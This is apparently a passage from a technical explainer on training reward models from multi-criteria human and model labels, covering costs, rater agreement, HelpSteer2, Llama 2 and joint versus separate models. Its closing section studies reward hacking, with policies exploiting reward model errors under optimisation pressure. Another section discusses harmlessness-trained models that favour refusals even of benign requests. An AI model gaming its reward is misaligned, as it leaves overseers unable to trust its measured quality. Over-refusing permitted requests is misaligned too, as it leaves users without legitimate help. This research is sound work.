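$T_{\text{together}}$ applies if one rater judges every criterion in one sitting. $T_{\text{separate}}$ applies if each criterion has its own sitting, usually with a different rater, who also has to read everything. The table uses illustrative times of four minutes for reading and 30 seconds per judgement, and the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid their workers.

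| Labels for one pair | Rater time | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One overall label | 4.5 minutes | $1.24 |
| Five criteria in one sitting | 6.5 minutes | $1.79 |
| Five criteria in five sittings | 22.5 minutes | $6.19 |

Labelling five criteria in a single sitting takes 44% longer than giving one overall label, while labelling them in separate sittings takes five times as long as the overall label. Separate sittings take longer because annotators reread the answers each time, so the difference is much smaller for short answers. If reading takes 20 seconds, five sittings take 250 seconds in total and a single sitting takes 170.

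Wu and colleagues had the same group of workers mark errors by type and give overall preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average. However, workers marked errors in only one answer, which they also had to correct, whereas they gave preferences by comparing four answers in six pairs. Error marking therefore took about four times as long per answer, but it produced more detailed data. The preferences yielded 14,981 training pairs after the researchers dropped ties. The error marks yielded about 15,400 labelled parts of sentences for relevance and 5,000 labelled sentences for factual accuracy.

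Wages vary widely between projects. Dai and colleagues paid between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour through a local company, about twice the local average. At $8 an hour, labelling a pair on five criteria in one sitting would cost $0.87. These sums leave out recruitment, training, inspection and the labelling company's margin.

### What a single sitting does to the ratings

The earlier comparison between 1,000 overall labels and 200 labels on each of five criteria ignored rater time. With the timings above, 1,000 overall labels take 75 hours. In that time, raters who judge each criterion in a separate sitting would produce 200 labels per criterion. The earlier result therefore still holds, and both methods estimate the equally weighted total with a variance of 0.004. Raters who judge all five criteria in a single sitting would produce 692 labels per criterion, which would reduce the variance of the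 total to about 0.0012 if a rater's errors on the five criteria are independent.

Such independence is unlikely. A rater who has formed a good impression of an answer may mark it up on everything, a tendency that psychologists call the halo effect. A confident, well-formatted answer could get a high mark for correctness because it looks good, for example. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total is

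$$\frac{1}{173}\cdot\frac{1+4\rho}{5}$$

where 173 is the information about each criterion, or 692 labels at 0.25 units each. The variance reaches 0.004 when $\rho$ is about 0.62. Below that, a single sitting is still the cheapest way to estimate the total.

The halo effect does more harm when the developer wants a separate score for each criterion. It makes the criteria look more alike than they are, and hides some of the conflicts that criterion labels are supposed to reveal. Extra raters help average out personal impressions, but not if nearly all of them get the same misleading impression from an answer.

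A developer can test for this in the pilot by labelling the same pairs both ways. If two criteria correlate at 0.9 when one person judges both but at 0.6 when different people judge them, the halo effect may explain part of the gap. Rater noise would also explain some of it, because two raters make separate mistakes even when they see the same quality. With the timings above, labelling 200 pairs in separate sittings would take 75 hours and cost about $1,240 in wages.

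### HelpSteer2: five ratings in one sitting

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe their labelling in unusual detail. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. The first HelpSteer had four answers per prompt, and the team reduced the number to lighten the mental load on annotators. Over 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The team sampled evenly across about 1,000 topics and gave the most complex prompts double weight. The labelling company Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who rated every answer on the five HelpSteer criteria.

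In the first HelpSteer, one person rated each answer. HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators per answer and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41.

Wang and colleagues measured inter-annotator agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

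Suppose two raters give the same answer to 85% of yes-or-no questions. If each says yes half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each says yes 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is 0.17. HelpSteer2 uses a weighted kappa that counts each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so ratings of 0 and 4 count 16 times as much as ratings of 3 and 4.

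| Criterion | Kappa at first | After improvements | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Several changes led to the improvement. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. Answers had up to five sets of ratings, and the team kept only the three that agreed most. It then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, about half of the annotations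 were left out of the dataset.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better rating, because keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises kappa even if nobody rates any better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa for the annotators' overall preferences rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when the team kept the three closest preferences for each pair and dropped the pairs with a wide spread, without collecting new labels. Such filtering removes careless work, but it also removes genuine differences of opinion, including those between raters who weight the criteria differently.

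Coherence had the lowest agreement at the start, and the guideline may be only part of the reason. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so most answers were near the top of the scale. As in the example with 90% yes answers, kappa can be low simply because the ratings vary little. Better definitions wouldn't fix this, but adding less coherent answers to the sample might.

NVIDIA hasn't published a price for HelpSteer2, but the cost formula gives a rough estimate. Rating two answers on five criteria means ten ratings, which take nine minutes, including reading, at the illustrative speeds. At $16.50 an hour, three annotators for each of the 10,681 pairs would cost about $79,000. Discarding half of the work doubles this to about $160,000, excluding the reviewers' pay and Scale AI's margin.

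### How many criteria NVIDIA really measured

In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings measured almost the same thing. Their correlation was 0.94, so either rating accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. By the arccosine formula, the higher-rated answer would differ between the two criteria in about 11% of pairs, or roughly 1,150 out of 10,681.

The first HelpSteer dataset shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. But correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three criteria added only about 0.3 percentage points.

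Part of this overlap is by design. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which build on the earlier ones, helpfulness is an overall rating that takes all the other criteria into account. Because a wrong answer is seldom useful, a developer should expect this rating to correlate strongly with correctness.

Raters' errors may account for some of the overlap too. Weighted kappa is close to a measure of reliability, meaning the share of variation in one person's ratings that comes from the answers and not from the rater. If that share is 0.79, the average of three raters has a reliability of

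$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

If raters made independent errors on helpfulness and correctness, these averages could not correlate above about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The observed correlation of 0.94 suggests that raters who misjudged one quality tended to misjudge the other in the same direction. The halo effect would produce this result, and so would missing a factual error, because the rater would then score both qualities too high.

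Complexity and verbosity correlate only weakly with helpfulness, but they describe an answer's style rather than its quality. They can still be worth collecting. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity separately is less likely to score an answer higher just for being long. On these figures, though, helpfulness and correctness effectively measure the same thing, coherence varies little, and the other two ratings describe style.

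A developer who saw such figures in a pilot could merge correctness and helpfulness, or redefine helpfulness to cover only what correctness leaves out, such as whether the answer suits the user's purpose. The developer could also drop coherence, unless harder prompts made it vary more. Wu and colleagues similarly merged the five types of faulty passage that their workers chose from into two, based on whether a worker needs the source text to spot the error. Incoherence, one of the original five, made up only about 1% of the errors.

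Correlation between two criteria is not enough reason to drop one, because the rare cases where they conflict can matter a great deal. If helpfulness and safety favoured the same answer on 99% of prompts, the remaining 1% could include all the dangerous ones. Collecting more prompts of that kind would make more sense than merging the criteria.

NVIDIA's later releases put more weight on overall preferences. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs of answers, each labelled with one overall preference and its strength. The labels come from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The guidelines still ask for five ratings, but they tie the preference closely to helpfulness. For example, annotators should normally mark an answer as "much better" if it scores at least two points higher on helpfulness.

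Even an overall verdict can depend on which company manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer "better", while those from a second company, Translated, hedged more, and their average verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

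### Whether separate labels raise agreement

Dai and colleagues compared separate and overall labels on answers from their first round of training. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons when they judged the two separately, and on 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

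The researchers also inspected a 10% sample of the work. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The higher figure may be inflated, because the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample.

These results suggest that people found the separate questions easier to answer consistently. When annotators give an overall preference, they can disagree about how the responses compare on each criterion and about how much each criterion matters. Separate labels remove the second source of disagreement. This should help most on prompts where the criteria conflict, and Dai and colleagues had chosen many such prompts.

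They also trained a policy on the overall labels. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than that of the policy trained on separate labels. The labels may not be the only reason, because the two policies also differed in the number of reward models and the training method, as in the comparison by Ji and colleagues.

Separate labels don't always bring higher agreement, since people can agree less about a criterion such as coherence than about which answer is better. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, before filtering, kappa for the five criteria ranged from 0.169 to 0.472, while kappa for overall preferences was 0.489. The comparison is imperfect because annotators rated single answers on a five-point scale but chose from six options when comparing pairs, and they had just rated both answers when they gave their preference.

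Concrete questions seem to help workers agree. In a sample of 300 answers, each checked by two workers, Wu and colleagues found agreement of 83% on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether the answer was incomplete. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers used whole sentences and parts of sentences as units. They report higher agreement on these questions than on overall comparisons, and attribute it to the more concrete definitions. Agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. For example, workers marked about 75% of answers as incomplete, so two people would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

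### Labels from a language model

Developers can have a language model supply the labels and then train a reward model on them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek did this for helpfulness. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order to reduce position bias. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The remaining 66,000 pairs represent at least 264,000 judgements, which would be very expensive to collect from people. The filter makes the labels more reliable but leaves the reward model with no training examples of narrow differences.

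The formula for labelling time also applies to language models, with tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in place of minutes. Suppose that a prompt and two answers take up 3,000 tokens and each verdict takes 100. One request for five verdicts uses 3,500 tokens, while five separate requests use 15,500. But a single request may produce something like the halo effect, because the earlier verdicts are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones.

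The order in which two answers appear can affect a model's labels much more than a person's. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human annotators chose the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of about five points. The paper cites earlier work that measured position bias of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude models acting as judges.

NVIDIA's researchers have other objections to labels from GPT-4, which supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. In 2023, they wrote that such labels were hard to trust unless people had checked them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, they add that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, and that it reached only 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. That figure applies to an old model, and current ones are far more capable. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict using its models' output to train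 competing models.

In a more recent test, reported in *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate the helpfulness of about 1,500 answers from the first HelpSteer. They averaged ten ratings per answer from each model, then selected the 30% of answers that model rated highest. The selected answers had average human ratings of 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku. A random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings gives 3.73, so the models' labels achieved a little under half of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall must come from the human ratings, because only one person rated each answer and no model could predict that person's mistakes.

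A developer who uses labels from a model can check them against human labels for a small sample, one criterion at a time. At the speeds assumed earlier, three people could compare 200 pairs on five criteria in 65 hours, for about $1,070 in wages. Having several people label each pair also shows how often they disagree, which gives a fairer standard for the model than a single person's verdict.

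## Training one model, several models, or one model with several outputs

After collecting the labels, a developer must decide how many models to train on them. A reward model consists of a body, which is a language model without its next-word layer, and a small head that turns the body's output into a score. A multi-output model uses one body for all the criteria, while separate models each have their own. Sharing a body takes much less compute, but some developers expect conflicting criteria to interfere with each other inside it.

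### Bodies, heads and forward passes

A body with 7 billion parameters typically represents a prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers. For each output, the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so one output needs 4,096 weights and five need 20,480, a tiny addition to 7 billion. Five separate models must each process the prompt and answer, which takes five forward passes instead of one. At two bytes per parameter, their weights fill 70 GB of memory, compared with 14 GB for one model.

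LoRA adapters save memory by letting several reward models share one copy of the model's body. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the body unchanged. Each criterion still needs its own pass through the model, because each adapter alters the calculations inside the body. In tests with GPT-2, Williams found that adapters worked as well as full models and took no more memory during policy training than a single reward model.

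| Design, with five criteria | Bodies in memory | Passes to score 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score model | 1 | 16 |
| Multi-output model | 1 | 16 |
| Separate models | 5 | 80 |
| Separate adapters on one body | 1 | 80 |

### Losses, and how criteria can interfere

Separate models are simple to train. Each has its own loss, and a developer can retrain one without touching the others. A single-score model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss, with or without a margin for strong preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces another way to use the strength of a preference, which is to multiply the loss by it:

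$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. With a margin, the scores must instead be further apart to reach the same loss. If the chosen answer leads by 6 points, the loss is about 0.05 with a margin of 3, while the scaled loss is below 0.01.

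A multi-output model adds up the losses for all its criteria. When a pair has only a safety label, the loss corrects only the safety output, but the correction also changes the shared body, and with it every other score. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two criteria's losses, which point in the directions that increase each loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on both criteria changes the first loss by approximately

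$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the second term is positive, and learning one criterion helps with the other. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the term is negative. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their product is −0.5. The bracket is then 0.5, so both criteria still improve, but more slowly. If the second criterion has three times as much data, its gradient might have length 3, and the product would be −1.5. The bracket is then −0.5, and the first criterion gets worse. Conflict between two criteria may therefore do little damage unless one of them also has much more data.

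A single-score model trained on both criteria has the further difficulty of using one output to score both. It can still do this if the prompt makes clear which criterion matters, as Bai and colleagues suggested for Anthropic's larger models.

### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for separate models, arguing that a single reward model would have to learn both which of two answers is better and which prompts are adversarial. Meta trained one model for helpfulness and one for safety, starting both from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. Meta's annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, following separate guidelines for the two criteria.

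Meta trained its helpfulness and safety reward models each on data for both criteria. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, plus 10% helpfulness data, which especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe.

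| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, "significantly better" only | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" only | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but by very different margins. The safety model was poor at judging helpfulness, while the helpfulness model came within 1.7 points of the safety model on Meta's safety data. The helpfulness model was also trained on many safety comparisons, so it is the closest in the table to a jointly trained model, and its results show little sign of harmful interference.

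Part of the 1.7-point gap comes from an extra term in the safety model's loss, rather than from splitting the models. The term used annotators' labels of which answers were safe. Without it, the safety model's accuracy was 63.7%, only 0.9 points above the helpfulness model's. The term also raised the share of unsafe answers that the model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Overall accuracy on safety data is also a poor guide to how well a model detects unsafe answers. In Meta's safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so most of the test measures how well the model predicts which of two equally safe or unsafe answers people preferred. The safety model picked the preferred answer in 56.9% of the pairs where both were safe and 59.9% of those where both were unsafe, compared with 94.3% of those where only the preferred answer was safe.

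Training a single model on all the helpfulness and safety data would settle whether one model can learn both criteria, but Touvron and colleagues report no such baseline. In an appendix on the tension between the criteria, they plot their two models' scores against each other and give two examples of disagreement. Some safe answers scored high on safety and low on helpfulness, and some unsafe ones did the reverse. This is good evidence that the criteria conflict, but one model might still have learned both. Touvron and colleagues say only that the tension may confuse a reward model during training.

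### Fifty-four small models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the comparison that Meta's paper lacks, though with much smaller models. They used three GPT-2 models and three SmolLM2 models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 data, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on both. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 54 single-score models, which they tested on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks.

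To measure interference, they calculated what share of the specialists' successes the mixed model kept:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{both}} \cap (C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}})|}{|C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}}|}$$

Each $C$ is the set of test items that a model got right. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives interfere substantially.

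Retention can understate how much a mixed model has kept, because the denominator includes every item that either specialist got right, even by luck. If both specialists chose independently at random between two answers, at least one of them would be right on 75% of items. A mixed model that copied the helpfulness specialist exactly would be right on 50%, so its retention would be 0.67 even though it had lost none of that specialist's accuracy.

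This matters because the two specialists often made opposite choices. On one set of adversarial instruction-following pairs, the helpfulness specialist scored 23%, the harmlessness specialist 74% and the mixed model 21%. Retention was only 0.24, although the mixed model did almost as well as the helpfulness specialist. The harmlessness specialist's 74% may not mean that it could identify the better answer. It scored 18% on easy instruction-following pairs, far below chance, so it seems to have favoured less forthcoming answers throughout, and those happened to be the correct ones in the adversarial set.

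Plain accuracy gives a milder picture. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the helpfulness specialists scored 51.3% and the mixed models 50.3%. On the harmlessness tasks the mixed models did lose ground, with about 61% against 71% for the harmlessness specialists. But five of those eight tasks reward only refusals, and two reward answering a harmless request that looks alarming. Averaging the published scores for each group separately changes the picture:

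| Trained on | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 95.9% | 8.7% |
| Helpfulness | 10.0% | 91.5% |
| Both | 66.0% | 60.9% |

The harmlessness specialists preferred the refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness specialists nearly always preferred the answer. Only the mixed models distinguished the two cases to any useful degree. With both groups of tasks weighted equally, the mixed models scored 63%, compared with 52% for the harmlessness specialists and 51% for the helpfulness specialists. A developer would not want to use either specialist alone, and would still need a way to decide which to trust on a given prompt when using both.

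The mixture was also about three-quarters helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues count 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public data. As the gradient example suggests, that imbalance alone could make the mixed models weaker on refusals. Giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight would have tested this explanation.

Interference was smaller in larger SmolLM2 models. The mixed model with 135 million parameters scored 50.7% on the harmlessness tasks, 18.6 points below its specialist. The gap was 8.3 points at 360 million parameters and 0.4 points at 1.7 billion, where the mixed model scored 72.1% and the specialist 72.5%. On held-out Anthropic data, the mixed models' accuracy was about 6, 4 and 1 points below the specialists' average, in order of increasing model size. The GPT-2 models show no clear trend, but they are older and the largest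 has fewer than a billion parameters.

Anthropic's 2022 experiments support this, since larger models depended less on the exact mixture. Together, these results suggest that interference between helpfulness and harmlessness is mostly a problem for small models, and companies usually use reward models many times larger than 1.7 billion parameters. However, none of these studies tested more than two criteria in this way at large scale.

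Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a cause inside the models. They silenced the 10% of neurons that were most active on a specialist's own kind of data. The harmlessness specialists lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness specialists lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They infer that the neurons for one criterion suppress performance on the other. The specialists shared about half of these neurons.

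A simpler explanation, that the models' choices became more random, would also fit much of this result. A model that always prefers refusals scores near 100% when refusal is right and near zero when answering is right, so any damage that makes its choices more random will move both scores towards 50%. On XSTest, a benchmark with both kinds of request, the harmlessness specialists fell from 99% to 71% when refusal was right and rose from 6% to 33% when answering was right.

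### A separate model for each principle

Both studies so far involved two criteria. Williams trained about a dozen reward models, covering principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the labels by choosing the better of two answers on one principle at a time, regardless of their other qualities. Williams compared these models with a single reward model that followed an earlier Anthropic method and was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices under broader principles.

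The combined models predicted human choices in Anthropic's test data more accurately than the single model did. Combined models based on GPT-2-medium even slightly outperformed a single model based on Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The models for individual principles also predicted GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels more accurately than the overall models predicted human ones, which fits the idea that narrow questions are easier to learn. However, this could also be because a language model's labels are more predictable than people's.

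Williams then trained policies and had crowdworkers compare them in live conversations, collecting more than 4,000 judgements for each pair of policies. The crowdworkers preferred the Llama 2 7B policy trained with separate reward models to the one trained with a single reward model by a large margin. The policy trained with the small GPT-2-medium reward models performed about as well as the one trained with a single full-sized reward model.

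The gain could have other causes. A dozen models can cancel out some of one another's errors even if they all learn the same thing, so Williams included a control with 12 models trained on the broad objective. The split version also used human preferences to set the weights for its principles, whereas the single model was trained only on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. This probably mattered little, because combination rules without fitted weights did equally well.

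The benefit also shrank with scale. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the policies, separate models won by a very wide margin with GPT-2-medium and by less with larger models. Williams warns that the method may help less with frontier models. As with interference, a large advantage from splitting in a small model can be a poor guide to the gain in a large one.

### One rating or five

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a matched comparison at a realistic size. Its reward models all started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and learned from the same prompts and answers. The labels were HelpSteer2's five ratings and the same annotators' direct comparisons. The scores below come from RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts.

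| Labels and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating only, squared error | 93.0 |
| All five ratings, squared error | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Adding four more ratings for every answer lowered the score by 0.6. The researchers' explanation is that a model learning only one rating has no conflicting objectives and needs no weighted sum for its final score, but they didn't test either part. With 2,985 prompts, each score has a chance error of about half a point, so the safest reading is that the extra ratings made no difference to accuracy. The five-rating model was slightly better on the hardest chat prompts, at 85.5 against 84.2, and slightly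 worse on the easy ones.

This is unsurprising, because most of HelpSteer2's other ratings either nearly duplicate the helpfulness rating or describe style. A developer who only wanted an accurate overall score could have avoided most of the rating work.

The choice of loss mattered more than the number of ratings. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference added 1.2 points over the plain version. In the best approach, the team first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training from its weights with the scaled loss on 6,766 comparisons. The comparisons seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, which makes sense because annotators often preferred one of two answers with equal ratings. Extrapolating from the first model's weights through the second's raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark's leaderboard in October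 2024.

That benchmark is now out of date. The top models scored around 94, which left little room to distinguish them. Some of its hardest questions use GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers. On those, NVIDIA's best model scored 11 to 19 points below a rival trained partly on GPT-4 labels, but the two were within about two points wherever people had supplied the answers. RewardBench 2, released in 2025, uses harder comparisons and, as Tanwar and Atanasova note, requires a reward model to find the best of several answers. A difference of 0.6 on the old benchmark may not carry over to the new one.

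### One body trained on comparisons and ratings

NVIDIA trained on ratings first and comparisons second, but a model can also learn from both at once, with one output for the overall preference and others for the criteria. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SMORM. Its loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons plus the average squared error of the criterion scores on a set of ratings. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts, so a developer can combine a large, cheap set of comparisons with a small, expensive set of ratings. One forward pass gives every score, and the developer can use the overall output alone, the average of the criterion outputs, or the average of both.

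The table gives RewardBench scores for each kind of output when trained alone and when trained jointly. The reward models were built on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The rating data was either HelpSteer2, with about 20,000 human-rated answers, or UltraFeedback, with about 240,000 answers rated by GPT models.

| Body and training data | Overall output, alone → joint | Criterion outputs, alone → joint |
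|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

Joint training improved both kinds of output every time, and the criterion outputs improved more. If the two kinds had interfered with each other, joint training would have made them worse. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because each joint model learned from two datasets and each baseline from only one, and the extra data might have helped even without joint training.

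Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the extra data. They turned the ratings into overall comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both. The joint model's criterion outputs scored 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and 56.3 with UltraFeedback, while a model trained on the ratings alone scored 51.3 and 50.0. So the second loss helps even without new labels, perhaps because it directly rewards putting answers in the right order. But none of these models did much better than guessing, which scores 50 on this benchmark.

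The relative weights of the losses also matter. With equal weights, both kinds of output beat their baselines. When the researchers gave the ratings ten times the weight of the comparisons, the overall output fell slightly below a model trained on comparisons alone. When they gave the ratings one-hundredth of the weight of the comparisons, the criterion outputs fell slightly below their baseline. We would expect both results from the gradient formula when one objective dominates.

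*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and weighted the two ratings according to the user's request. The test was whether a reward model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the weighted total, for pairs at least two points apart.

A model with a single output was right on 79.1% of these pairs. A sequential design, which first learned the two criteria and then fed their scores into a small second network, reached 85.5%. A parallel design, which learned the criteria and the weighted total together, reached 96.3%. The parallel design also scored higher than the sequential one on the individual criteria. On harmlessness, it reached 92.6%, compared with 87.9%.

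Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's result to errors in the criterion scores that carry over into the total. A simpler additional reason is probably that the right weights depended on the user's request, but the second network received only the two scores. The parallel and single-output models both received the request, but the single-output model was trained only on the total. The experiment is good evidence for training the total and its parts together when the balance between criteria changes from prompt to prompt. However, it did not test separate models, and its test labels came from the same GPT-4o procedure as its training labels.

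### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure how well a reward model works when a policy is optimized against it and can exploit its errors. The usual test for reward hacking tracks the policy's score from a second, more reliable "gold" reward model, used in place of human judges.

Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by taking prompts from Unified-Feedback, a different source than the reward models' training data. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. The joint model was also trained on HelpSteer2's ratings of answers already in those comparisons, so it had more labels but no new text. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback.

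They applied pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling with n from 1 to 405. The KL divergence from the original policy is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing the best of 405 answers corresponds to a divergence of 5, and the best of 16 to about 1.8. The other was policy training on 20,000 prompts with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which gave the policy every opportunity to exploit errors.

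Two existing defences each failed one of the tests. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, raised the gold score during policy training, but the score fell under best-of-n sampling as n grew. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, did modestly well under best-of-n sampling, but its gold score fell during policy training, so a policy can evidently exploit things other than length.

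Averaging the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on the five ratings, worked better than either defence. The gold score rose steadily in both tests. Under best-of-n sampling, though, the average did worse than the comparison-trained model alone, because the ratings model had learned from far less data and scored responses poorly. Adding a separate model to cover more criteria can therefore make a reward worse if that model is weak.

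The joint model outperformed all of these. Its advantage over the pair of separate models is the most informative result, because both arrangements used comparisons and ratings and differed mainly in whether the two kinds of output shared a body. With a shared body, what the model learned from the comparisons also helped it learn from the small set of ratings, and it needed half as many passes. The joint model's overall output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the criterion outputs, so the extra outputs can improve training even if the developer ignores them afterwards.

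The risk of hacking also depended on the size of the reward model. With Mistral 7B as the body, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still reached higher gold scores. In a further test on 500 familiar prompts, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained with the joint model's overall output to those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 71–76% of cases. The gold model and GPT-4o are both substitutes for human judges, and a policy could learn to score well with either without improving.

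To explain why the overall output is enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average of the criterion scores:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;\ge\; c\,r_{\text{overall}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that depend on the data. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, an answer with an overall score of 2 must average at least 0.8 across the criteria. With two criteria, scores of 3 for helpfulness and −1.4 for safety would satisfy that, because the guarantee applies only to the average and not to each criterion.

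The proof also assumes that the criterion ratings, taken together, rise with the overall preference. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where no criterion correlates negatively with helpfulness. If the criteria conflict with the overall preference strongly enough, $c$ falls to zero and the guarantee no longer holds. That could happen if annotators preferred helpful answers to dangerous prompts while most of the criteria measured kinds of harm.

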